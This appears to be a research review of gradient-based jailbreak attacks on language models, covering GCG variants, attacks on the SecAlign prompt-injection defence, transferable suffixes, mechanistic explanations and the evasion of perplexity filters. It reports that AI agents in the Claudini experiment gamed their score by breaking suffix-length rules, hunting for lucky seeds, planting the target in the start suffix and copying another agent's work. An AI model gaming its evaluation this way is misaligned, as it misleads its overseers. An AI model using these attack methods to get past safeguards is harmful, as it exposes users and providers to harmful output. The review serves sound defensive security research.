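In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) kept GCG unchanged but moved the adversarial tokens to the front of the request. They optimised adversarial texts for 100 harmful requests on each of five open models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

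| Model | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is consistently better, and with 100 requests the small gaps may be due to chance. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each finished text in both positions and counted the attack as successful if either worked. This raised the prefix attack's success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Part of any such increase comes from having two attempts, but a test that only appends suffixes can miss attacks that work.

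### When the search fails

GCG can fail to find a suffix even when one exists. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, attacked LLaDA, a model that fills in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Their suffix attacks mostly failed on 50 prompts, even though they used the version without instruction tuning. But estimating LLaDA's loss takes many runs of the model, so they ran only 60 steps of 32 candidates, or 1,920 candidates instead of 256,000. The loss also predicted success poorly. In one set of ten edited prompts, the only one that drew a harmful answer had the third-highest loss. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether diffusion models resist suffixes.

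Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) provide a much clearer case in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as an email, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. This differs from a jailbreak, but GCG can optimise a suffix for the hidden instruction in the same way. The defence, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer replies that answer the user over replies that obey the hidden instruction. Ordinary GCG rarely succeeded against this defence.

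Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses copies of the model that the developer saved during this training. The search first attacks the undefended model, which is easy. It then starts from the resulting suffix to attack a copy from slightly later in training, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring copies differ little, so a suffix that stops working usually needs only a few more search steps to work again. For Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues used 102 of 898 copies, mostly from points where training was changing the model a lot. They counted an attack as successful if the reply began with a harmless marker word.

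| Attack on the defended Llama-3-8B | New suffix for each of 50 prompts | One suffix, 198 unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps per prompt | 6% | 0% |
| GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | 12% | 0% |
| Checkpoint-GCG | 88% | 75.3% |

GCG gained almost nothing from the same number of steps, so extra computation does not explain the gap. The suffixes that Checkpoint-GCG found work on the finished model, so they existed and ordinary GCG had failed to find them. Better-known improvements helped much less on this model. Starting from a suffix that had worked on another prompt gave 16%, and so did swapping several tokens at once.

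An outside attacker would not normally have the saved copies, but for open models Yang and colleagues made substitutes by blending the weights of the undefended and defended versions in 51 proportions. With these, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts. The sample is small, but it shows that the method does not depend on the developer's private files. A developer who tests a defence only with standard GCG can therefore easily conclude that the model is robust when the search was too weak to find a working suffix.

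### Agents that write the search algorithm

*Claudini* used AI agents to improve the search. An agent received code for the 33 published methods, their results, and a script that tested any new method with a fixed suffix length and compute budget. It read the results, wrote a new optimiser in Python, ran it on a computing cluster and used the outcome to plan the next version. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the programs that searched for adversarial suffixes, not the suffixes themselves.

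The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a given safety policy. An attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its methods on one harmful query with a small budget. The researchers then ran the finished methods on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, with 300 times the budget per query.

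| Method | Success on the 40 held-out queries | Loss on the held-out queries | Loss on the development query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's best, second run | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent's best, first run | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The published methods did better on the development query but much worse on the others. The reported scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each run's best version by its success on the held-out queries. But they picked the strongest published method the same way, and the difference between 32 successes and 19 is too large to dismiss as luck. An appendix gives 40% instead of 75% for the first run's algorithm, without explaining the discrepancy. To complete a jailbreak, an attacker who gets past this filter still needs a harmful answer from the model behind it.

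In a separate run, the agent made 100 attempts at the random-token task, switching from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B as progress stalled. On new targets for Qwen, its version 82 reached a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the best published method after tuning. The typical target token had a probability of about 77% with version 82 and about 9% with the published method.

The researchers then tested the new optimisers on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model with a newer version of the SecAlign defence. On 50 instructions, the best agent-written methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best tuned published method. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so their methods' success did not depend only on quirks of the development task.

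However, version 82 did worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B, one of the models used in development. Its loss there was 4.49, compared with 4.15 for plain GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG. Its average loss across the five models was still lower than tuned I-GCG's, at 1.85 against 2.51, mostly because of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

### Mostly old ideas in new combinations

The algorithms contain little that is new. The first run against the safeguard model combined MAC's running average with TAO's way of choosing swaps. It raised the weight on past gradients from 0.4 to about 0.9 and changed two tokens per candidate for the first 80% of the search, then one. The second run combined GCG with merged swaps and an older technique called iterated local search. After every 3% of the budget, the program changed a few tokens of its best suffix at random and searched again from there, which helps when no single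 swap lowers the loss.

On the random-token task, the agent combined ADC with the gradient rescaling from I-GCG. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model tested as an alternative agent, independently found the same combination. Version 63 of the method uses a learning rate of 10 instead of ADC's 160, but each search moves at the same rate as before because the agent's version sums the loss over the parallel searches, while ADC averages it over 16. The substantive changes were the rescaled gradients and a cut from 16 parallel searches to 6, which leaves more steps for each.

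The agents did much worse without the library of earlier work. When they started with only GCG and internet access, Claude's best development loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. This test still did not show what an agent can invent from nothing, because Claude found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

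The researchers describe the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. They suspect that their set-up discouraged new ideas, because an agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything from a change. This is plausible, but they did not test a different set-up. They showed that combining and tuning known methods was enough to beat each of those methods on most of the tests, which suggests that earlier researchers had left many easy improvements unexplored.

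### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. From about version 95 of the first safeguard run, Claude tried longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the suffix the previous one had found. The development loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but these versions did not help on the held-out queries.

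GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that a 15-token suffix has room for the ten target tokens, and put the target into the starting suffix. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new random targets, the lowest of any agent's method. Testing on held-out targets did not reveal the shortcut because it works equally well on all of them. On Meta-SecAlign, the same method did worse than the tuned published methods. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up Claude's current solutions on the shared cluster and began to build on them, so the researchers restarted the run from an earlier point. The loop mostly ran unsupervised, but the results still depended on people checking what the agents did.

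### Cost and access

A small research group could run an agent-written search. The Claude runs used a $200 subscription and five A100 graphics processors. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment on the random-token task, or about 32 hours for 100 experiments. The researchers argue that any new defence should withstand this kind of attack before anyone calls it robust. That seems a reasonable minimum for defences whose developers can give the agent full access, because standard GCG made SecAlign look much stronger than it was.

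The attacks need much more access than most attackers have. Every optimiser the agents produced needs the target's weights to compute gradients. On Meta-SecAlign, the researchers also fed token IDs directly to the model, and some suffixes would turn into different tokens if someone typed them as text. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who runs the model, and an attacker who can only send text might do worse.

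## Suffixes that work across requests and models

GCG was meant to find a universal suffix, one that would work on many requests and also transfer to models whose weights are secret. Its results on commercial chatbots made the attack famous.

### One suffix for many requests

To find such a suffix, Zou and colleagues keep GCG's loop but score every candidate on several requests at once. Each request $x^{(j)}$ has its own target string and its own token-forcing loss $\mathcal{L}_j$, and the search looks for the suffix $p$ that minimises the sum:

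$$\sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \mathcal{L}_j\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\right)$$

The double bar means that the suffix follows the request, and $m_c$ is the number of requests currently in the search. Suppose that the tiny model from the toy example also refuses to name an animal:

| Suffix | Loss, "Name a colour" | Loss, "Name an animal" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp river | 2.12 | 4.61 | 6.73 |
| kite lamp | 3.00 | 2.30 | 5.30 |

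A search for the colour request alone would choose "lamp river", but the shared search chooses "kite lamp".

The program also builds its shortlists of swaps from summed gradients. It first limits the length of each request's gradient so that one very large gradient can't determine every swap. The search begins with a single request and adds the next one only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for every request from the start.

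A single suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 other requests on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B. Suffixes tailored to single requests had succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama-2, so the shared suffix did better even on requests it was not optimised on. This may be partly because the shared search uses more computation, checking each candidate on up to 25 requests. An easy request may also lead the search to a suffix that helps with harder ones.

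### Several models at once

To make a suffix transfer to other models, the attacker adds the losses of several models to the sum. This is straightforward if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because their gradients then cover the same vocabulary. The search takes a lot of computation, though. With 25 requests and four models, the exact check of one candidate takes up to 100 forward passes, so 500 steps with 512 candidates each take up to 25.6 million.

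Zou and colleagues made three suffixes this way. Two came from separate runs on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third from those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to commercial models, with these success rates:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
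| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

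The last row allows up to four attempts per request, one with each of the three short suffixes and one with the joined suffix. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so its 66% success rate is based on up to 32 replies per request. Claude 2's 2.1% is about eight of the 388 requests.

Elsewhere, the paper gives different figures for the two OpenAI models. Its results overview reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and attributes them to suffixes optimised on the two Vicuna models. In the table, however, the better of those suffixes reaches only about 34% on either OpenAI model. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for both. The table's figures of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, within four attempts, are the safest to use because only the table comes with a full procedure.

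In the run on four models, transfer improved during the first half as the loss fell, then got worse as the loss levelled off, apparently because the search had begun to fit quirks of those four models. An attacker who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, as Zou and colleagues did, may therefore miss the one that transfers best.

### Did Vicuna's training help?

Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna is partly a copy of it. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. If this explanation is right, the low attack success rate on Claude 2 may be weak evidence of Claude 2's robustness, because none of the source models were copies of it.

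They proposed to test the conjecture by training copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those. In a similar experiment they did run, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from the other source models. If the conjecture is right, the gain should be larger on Claude than on the other targets, but the result is averaged over a set of target models, so it can't show this.

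The source models mattered for other targets too. On Claude 1, the success rate with a single suffix rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when the search also used the Guanaco models. But this comparison uses only one or two suffixes for each set of models, and GCG's results vary a lot from run to run.

### A wider test on open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the attack on 13 open models, using three suffixes for each set of source models. They subtracted each target model's success rate without a suffix from its rate with one, so that harmful requests the model already answered did not inflate the result. They used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge the replies.

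The suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some models but on average had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, a family of methods that includes RLHF. Suffixes optimised on such models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Among closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

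Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to attack. In the clearest comparison, Meade and colleagues took the base model behind Llama-2's official chat version and trained it on that version's replies. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of plain harmful requests, almost as rarely as the official version. Yet GCG began to find working suffixes for it within the first few steps, and took much longer to find any for the official version.

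This doesn't prove that preference optimisation itself protects a model. Meta's chat model also had far more safety training than another version in the comparison, which was trained on a few hundred safety examples. OpenChat-3.5 also resisted the transferred suffixes, although it had no preference optimisation for safety.

Other measurements make the resistance look less uniform. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports an 81.2% success rate for ordinary multi-request GCG on a version of Starling that Meade and colleagues count among the resistant models. That figure comes from HarmBench's classifier and includes any requests that Starling answers without a suffix, which may explain part of the gap. On Llama-2-7B, the same kind of attack reached 19.5% on HarmBench, while Zou and colleagues had found 84% on their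 own requests, so these rates can't all describe a fixed property of the models.

Meade and colleagues also limited each search to 24 hours and do not rule out transferable suffixes for the resistant models. That caution is warranted because ordinary GCG missed many suffixes on SecAlign. Their results do refute the stronger reading of the 2023 paper, that anyone who runs GCG on a small open model can expect the suffix to work on other models.

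### Pushing against the refusal direction

Some suffixes contain readable fragments instructing the model to begin with the affirmative opening, and these suffixes may transfer because other models can follow the same instruction. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such fragments appear more often when the search covers more requests and models. But many working suffixes contain nothing readable, so researchers have looked inside the models for an explanation.

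Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, start from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They measure how far a suffix moves a request back along that direction $v$:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

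If the product with $v$ is 4 for the request alone and 1 with the suffix, the push is 3. On this account, a suffix should transfer when it produces a large push on the new request or model, and requests that only weakly activate the refusal direction should be easier to jailbreak.

The researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, generating 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. In all four models, suffixes that produced a larger push succeeded more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. When the researchers considered all the factors together, success was also more likely in three of the models when the refusal direction was only weakly activated. Similarity in meaning between two requests barely mattered.

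The strong correlation with push is partly expected. The researchers measured push at the last token of the instruction, close to where the model begins to refuse or comply, and the refusal direction is by construction a good indicator of which it will do. A large push is therefore partly another measure of the jailbreak's success. It doesn't explain why the same string of tokens would produce that push in two different models.

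Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse, and the push and the request's initial activation predicted which ones would succeed. Suffixes from Qwen2.5 had too few successes on Llama 3.2 to find any significant pattern.

They also added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The best of six weights raised the share of successful request-suffix pairs from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the largest weights lowered it. Rewording requests so that they activated the refusal direction less made jailbreaks slightly more likely, with correlations of only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewording by hand had a much larger effect in 2023, when one of GCG's designers, given 30 seconds per request, got nearly all the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 to work. The refusal direction may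 therefore capture only part of why some wordings work better than others.

### Taking over the last tokens before the reply

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) looks at an earlier stage of the same process. Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into a model's representation of the current one. The template tokens that open the model's turn come between the user's message and the reply, and any information they carry into the reply has to reach them through attention.

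On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of them failed. Most still failed even when the researchers started the reply with an affirmative opening, so the suffix does more than make the model say "Sure". In a second experiment, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request. This change alone made most of the failed attacks succeed.

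They then measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. If each earlier token $i$ contributes a vector $y_i$ and these add up to $y$, the share of a suffix $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{\langle \sum_{i \in S} y_i,\; y\rangle}{\|y\|^2}$$

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and the suffix's share is 12/16, or 0.75. GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the share of other added texts, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's own share shrank to almost nothing in the later layers.

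If this account is right, a suffix with a larger share should work on more requests, because it outweighs whatever the request contributes. Across 350 suffixes, each optimised for a single request, the rank correlation between the share at layer 20 and the number of requests jailbroken was 0.55. The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that ended in refusal, so a large share doesn't simply reflect a successful attack.

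Their intervention also had a larger effect than the one based on push. A version of GCG that rewards attention to the suffix, still optimised on one request, raised the average share of requests jailbroken from 11% to 21% on Gemma-2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens cut the success of existing GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. These prompts came from attacks on the unmodified models, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack.

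The two explanations are compatible. If the suffix reduces the request's influence on the last tokens before the reply, those tokens carry less evidence of harm, and their activations should move away from the refusal direction. The model can still answer the request because the reply's tokens can attend to the request directly.

But if a suffix dominates attention without lowering the refusal signal, it should succeed if only its share of attention matters and fail if success depends on lowering that signal. Some failed GCG attacks did have large shares of attention, which suggests that dominating attention is not enough. The main attention experiments also tested new requests to the same model, so they don't show that a suffix which dominates attention in Vicuna will do so in GPT-4.

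### Reusing suffixes that worked

Even a suffix that fails on a new model may be a good place to start a search. Liu and colleagues first optimise a suffix on one model for only the first token of the target string, such as "Sure". They then continue optimising it on a second model for the full target. Zou and colleagues had rejected such a short target as too risky, but Liu and colleagues use it only in the first stage. The table shows success rates on unseen HarmBench requests, and each method had 500 steps in total.

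| Where the first stage ran | Llama-2 as target | OpenChat-3.5 as target | Mistral as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first stage (multi-request GCG) | 19.5% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Starling | 29.6% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama-2 | 39.0% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Mistral | 28.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 25.2% | 81.1% | 78.6% |

Starting the suffix search on another model and finishing it on the target beat plain GCG on Llama-2 and OpenChat-3.5, but running both stages on the target did better still. Much of the gain may therefore come from splitting the search into two stages rather than from anything learned on the other model. The second stage also requires the target's weights, so this kind of transfer reduces the compute needed for white-box attacks but can't be used against closed models.

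AmpleGCG, a method from 2024, trains a language model on suffixes that succeeded. The trained model then generates new suffixes without a gradient search. Each extra suffix takes little compute, so AmpleGCG's success rates are hard to interpret without the number of suffixes tried per request.

### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

The transfer rates above come from closed models from 2023 and open models from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot be assumed to apply to current systems. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced an interview with Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the GCG paper and now runs the security company Gray Swan AI. The summary mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but it names no study, model or success rate. Fredrikson may have meant the 2023 results, so the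 remark is weak evidence about newer models.

Some recent closed models have universal jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports hundreds on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a risk area. It combined publicly documented techniques and tested them directly on each model, so the results don't show how often a suffix optimised on an open model would work on any of the four.

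## Readable attack text and perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes usually look like nonsense because the search checks only whether a token lowers the loss, not whether it makes sense after the previous one. This makes them easy for defenders to look for. An application can use a language model to measure how improbable a message is, and reject very improbable messages before they reach the chatbot.

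### Measuring perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three words of a message. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Replacing the last word with one that is a thousand times less likely raises the perplexity to 40.

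The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold. A long, ordinary request can hide a strange suffix. If a 40-token request has a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 100. A windowed filter scores short stretches of text separately and rejects the prompt if any stretch is too improbable. A ten-token window inside that suffix would still score around 10,000.

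Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters on GCG prompts for five open models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so only the suffix could trigger the filter. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others.

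They then let the attacker respond by adding a fluency term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At this weight the attack worked little better than sending the request with no suffix, and it did worse with larger weights. This was partly due to the suffix length. At the same weight, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for the usual twenty tokens, and passed the windowed filter more often.

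The windowed filter also rejected 9% of harmless instructions on average, and 15% when Vicuna computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered this rate too high for a filter that discards flagged messages, but acceptable for one that passes them on to further checks. They also warned that the defence might work only because text optimisers were weak.

### Building fluency into the search

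Later attacks build fluency into how they propose text. AutoDAN, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, writes its suffix from left to right. For each new token, it combines the gradient of the attack loss with the model's own next-token probabilities to make a shortlist, then scores the shortlisted tokens exactly on both counts. (A different attack, also called AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm.)

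In the toy example, suppose that adding "river" gives "Sure" a probability of 0.12 but has only a 0.001 chance of coming next in ordinary text. "Please" gives "Sure" a probability of 0.05 and has a 0.2 chance of coming next. If fluency counts half as much as the attack, the scores are

$$\log 0.12 + 0.5\log 0.001 = -5.57 \qquad \log 0.05 + 0.5\log 0.2 = -3.80$$

so the search picks "please", although "river" is the stronger attack. Where many words could plausibly come next, their probabilities differ less and the attack term has more say. The price is that the search gives up some attack strength at almost every step, and it can't go back to change an early word as GCG can.

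BEAST needs no gradients. It uses a beam search, which keeps several unfinished suffixes at once, extends each with tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, and retains the extensions with the lowest attack loss. The text stays fluent only because the sampled tokens are likely ones. The original program stops after one minute. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) let it run for longer in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* and still measured an average success rate of only 10% over ten models.

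COLD-Attack works with continuous values, as PGD does. It stores a score for every vocabulary token at every suffix position and adjusts these scores to lower an "energy", a weighted sum of terms for the target string, fluency and avoiding refusal words. It adds random noise at each step so that it samples from low-energy suffixes instead of converging on one. Like PGD, it can lose some precision when it converts the scores to real tokens at the end.

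*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared COLD-Attack with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, running each method for 300 steps. On Llama-3, COLD-Attack took 1.7 hours for the whole set and GCG took 16.1. A perplexity filter cut COLD-Attack's success rate from 35% to 26% and GCG's from 42% to 0%. COLD-Attack's success rate varied widely across models, with 89% on Mistral and 13% on Qwen2.5. The exact rates deserve some caution because Xiu and colleagues were comparing COLD-Attack with their own attack and used their own scorer.

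AdvPrompter, also from 2024, trains a suffix writer as AmpleGCG does, but alternates between searching for strong suffixes and fine-tuning the writer on them. Because the writer is a language model, its suffixes are in more or less ordinary language. The attacker must train the writer before attacking and needs more from the target than its text replies. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, object that AdvPrompter is designed to produce suffixes for many models, so it adapts poorly to any one of them, and that its search for training examples is inefficient because it still works token by token, like Zhu's AutoDAN. They were proposing a competing suffix writer, but both objections follow from AdvPrompter's design.

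### Diffusion models as a source of candidates

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, keep GCG's propose-and-check loop but replace the gradient with a diffusion language model like LLaDA, which can suggest tokens that fit the text on both sides. Their method, GCD, writes the whole prompt instead of a suffix:

1. Start with 80 masked tokens.
2. Pick 20 positions at random and ask the diffusion model for the 32 most probable tokens at each.
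3. Choose 64 of these candidates to test.
4. For each candidate, let the diffusion model fill any remaining masks in one pass, so that the target model receives complete text.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, which combines the token-forcing loss with a penalty for high perplexity.

Turbal and colleagues tested attacks on 48 requests, allowing up to an hour per attack. Their filter rejected any prompt above the 90th percentile of perplexity for real user messages, so it would also reject a tenth of those messages. The filter did not change the results for GCD or the genetic AutoDAN.

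| Target model | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | Genetic AutoDAN, either way | GCD, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

GCD's advantage over GCG is probably smaller than it looks. The target models ran at reduced numerical precision, but GCG reached 25% on Llama-3-8B at normal precision. GCD also generates full replies for many successful candidates, scores them with a language model and submits the best, so it makes more attempts than the table shows.

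The paper attributes the readable text to the diffusion model, but its tests suggest the penalty is mainly responsible. Without the penalty, average perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 78 to 949, and the success rate with the filter applied fell from 85% to 17%. The diffusion model seems to matter because it supplies candidates that can satisfy both parts of the loss, which GCG's candidates failed to do in 2023. An attack took 16 minutes on average on Llama-3-8B and 37 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The method needs no gradients, but the attacker must be able to get the probability the target model assigns to any text they choose.

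### One fluency limit for every attack

Turbal and colleagues did not adapt GCG to the filter, so its scores of zero don't show how well an adapted version could do. Boreiko and colleagues had tested this a year earlier. They adapted five attacks to the same fluency limit and counted the computation in FLOPs.

For the limit they used a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting pairs in a large collection of text:

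$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

If "lamp" occurs 1,000 times and "river" follows it twice, the probability of "river" after "lamp" is 0.002. The researchers add one to the count of every pair so that no probability is zero. The counts came from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, Reddit posts and other text. This model is crude, but it gives a text the same score whichever chatbot is under attack, requires only a table lookup, and shows which pairs made the text improbable.

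A prompt passed if the perplexity of every eight-token window was below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of normal text. This is so lenient that a window can pass even if the bigram model predicts it worse than a uniform random guess over the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens would. An attack that passes may therefore still be unreadable.

Most of the adaptations were simple. GCG considered only swaps that passed the filter. BEAST and the genetic AutoDAN discarded candidates that failed it, as did PAIR, which uses an attacker model to rewrite the request. PRS puts the request in a handwritten template and improves a suffix by random token swaps. Its adapted version accepted a swap only if it lowered the loss and passed the filter, and drew new tokens from the 100,000 most common pairs. The table gives average success rates over ten open models and 300 HarmBench requests.

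| Attack | Original, no limit | Adapted, under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter cut the success rates of PRS and GCG to almost zero until the attacks were adapted to it. The adapted versions outperformed the attacks designed to produce fluent text. PRS came first on all ten models. GCG came second, though less clearly, since the genetic version of AutoDAN beat it on four of them. PRS's lead doesn't come from token search alone, because it also benefits from a handwritten template.

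These results overturn the more hopeful reading of the 2023 experiment. One likely reason for the different results is that Jain and colleagues put fluency and attack strength in a single loss, so GCG had to trade one against the other. A fixed perplexity limit only rules out some candidates and leaves the search free among the rest. The lenient threshold must also have helped the attack.

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to the older kind of windowed filter, in which the target model computes the perplexity. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against either this filter or the bigram one, compared with 90% without a filter. The bigram filter raised the median computation from $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, and the model-based filter raised it to $2.3 \times 10^{17}$. They argue that the model-based filter only looks stronger, because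 researchers with a fixed compute budget may give up before the attack succeeds. Jain and colleagues had argued that a defence is worth having if it greatly raises the resources an attacker needs. The roughly sevenfold increase over no filter probably wouldn't deter someone who can already run the attack.

A stricter limit works better but rejects more normal text. When the threshold rejected 5% of normal text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Those rejections would fall unevenly across languages. Even the lenient filter rejected 29% of requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

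### What perplexity filters catch now

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter against 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. They ran the prompts on six open models at five thresholds, which gives 3,000 records. The perplexity detector fired on none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. (A separate token-ratio rule, which the paper hardly explains, filtered out 803 records.)

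The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, all in fluent language and none optimised against the filter. The test therefore confirms that perplexity filters miss role-play and similar jailbreaks, as their designers had already conceded, but it provides no new evidence about suffixes.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) measures how far the score of the top refusal word exceeds that of the top agreeing word at the first token of the reply. It builds suffixes from tokens that are already plausible under the model, choosing those that close this gap. The search needs no gradients and finds eight suffixes in about two minutes on one graphics processor, using about a seventeenth of the computation that a newer version of GCG needs for a comparable set.

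An attack counted as successful if any of eight suffixes worked, and the results are averages over 13 open models. The random suffixes and the GCG suffixes had "Sure, here's" added.

| Suffixes | No filter | Perplexity filter on the prompt | Llama Guard 3 on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-gap steering | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |
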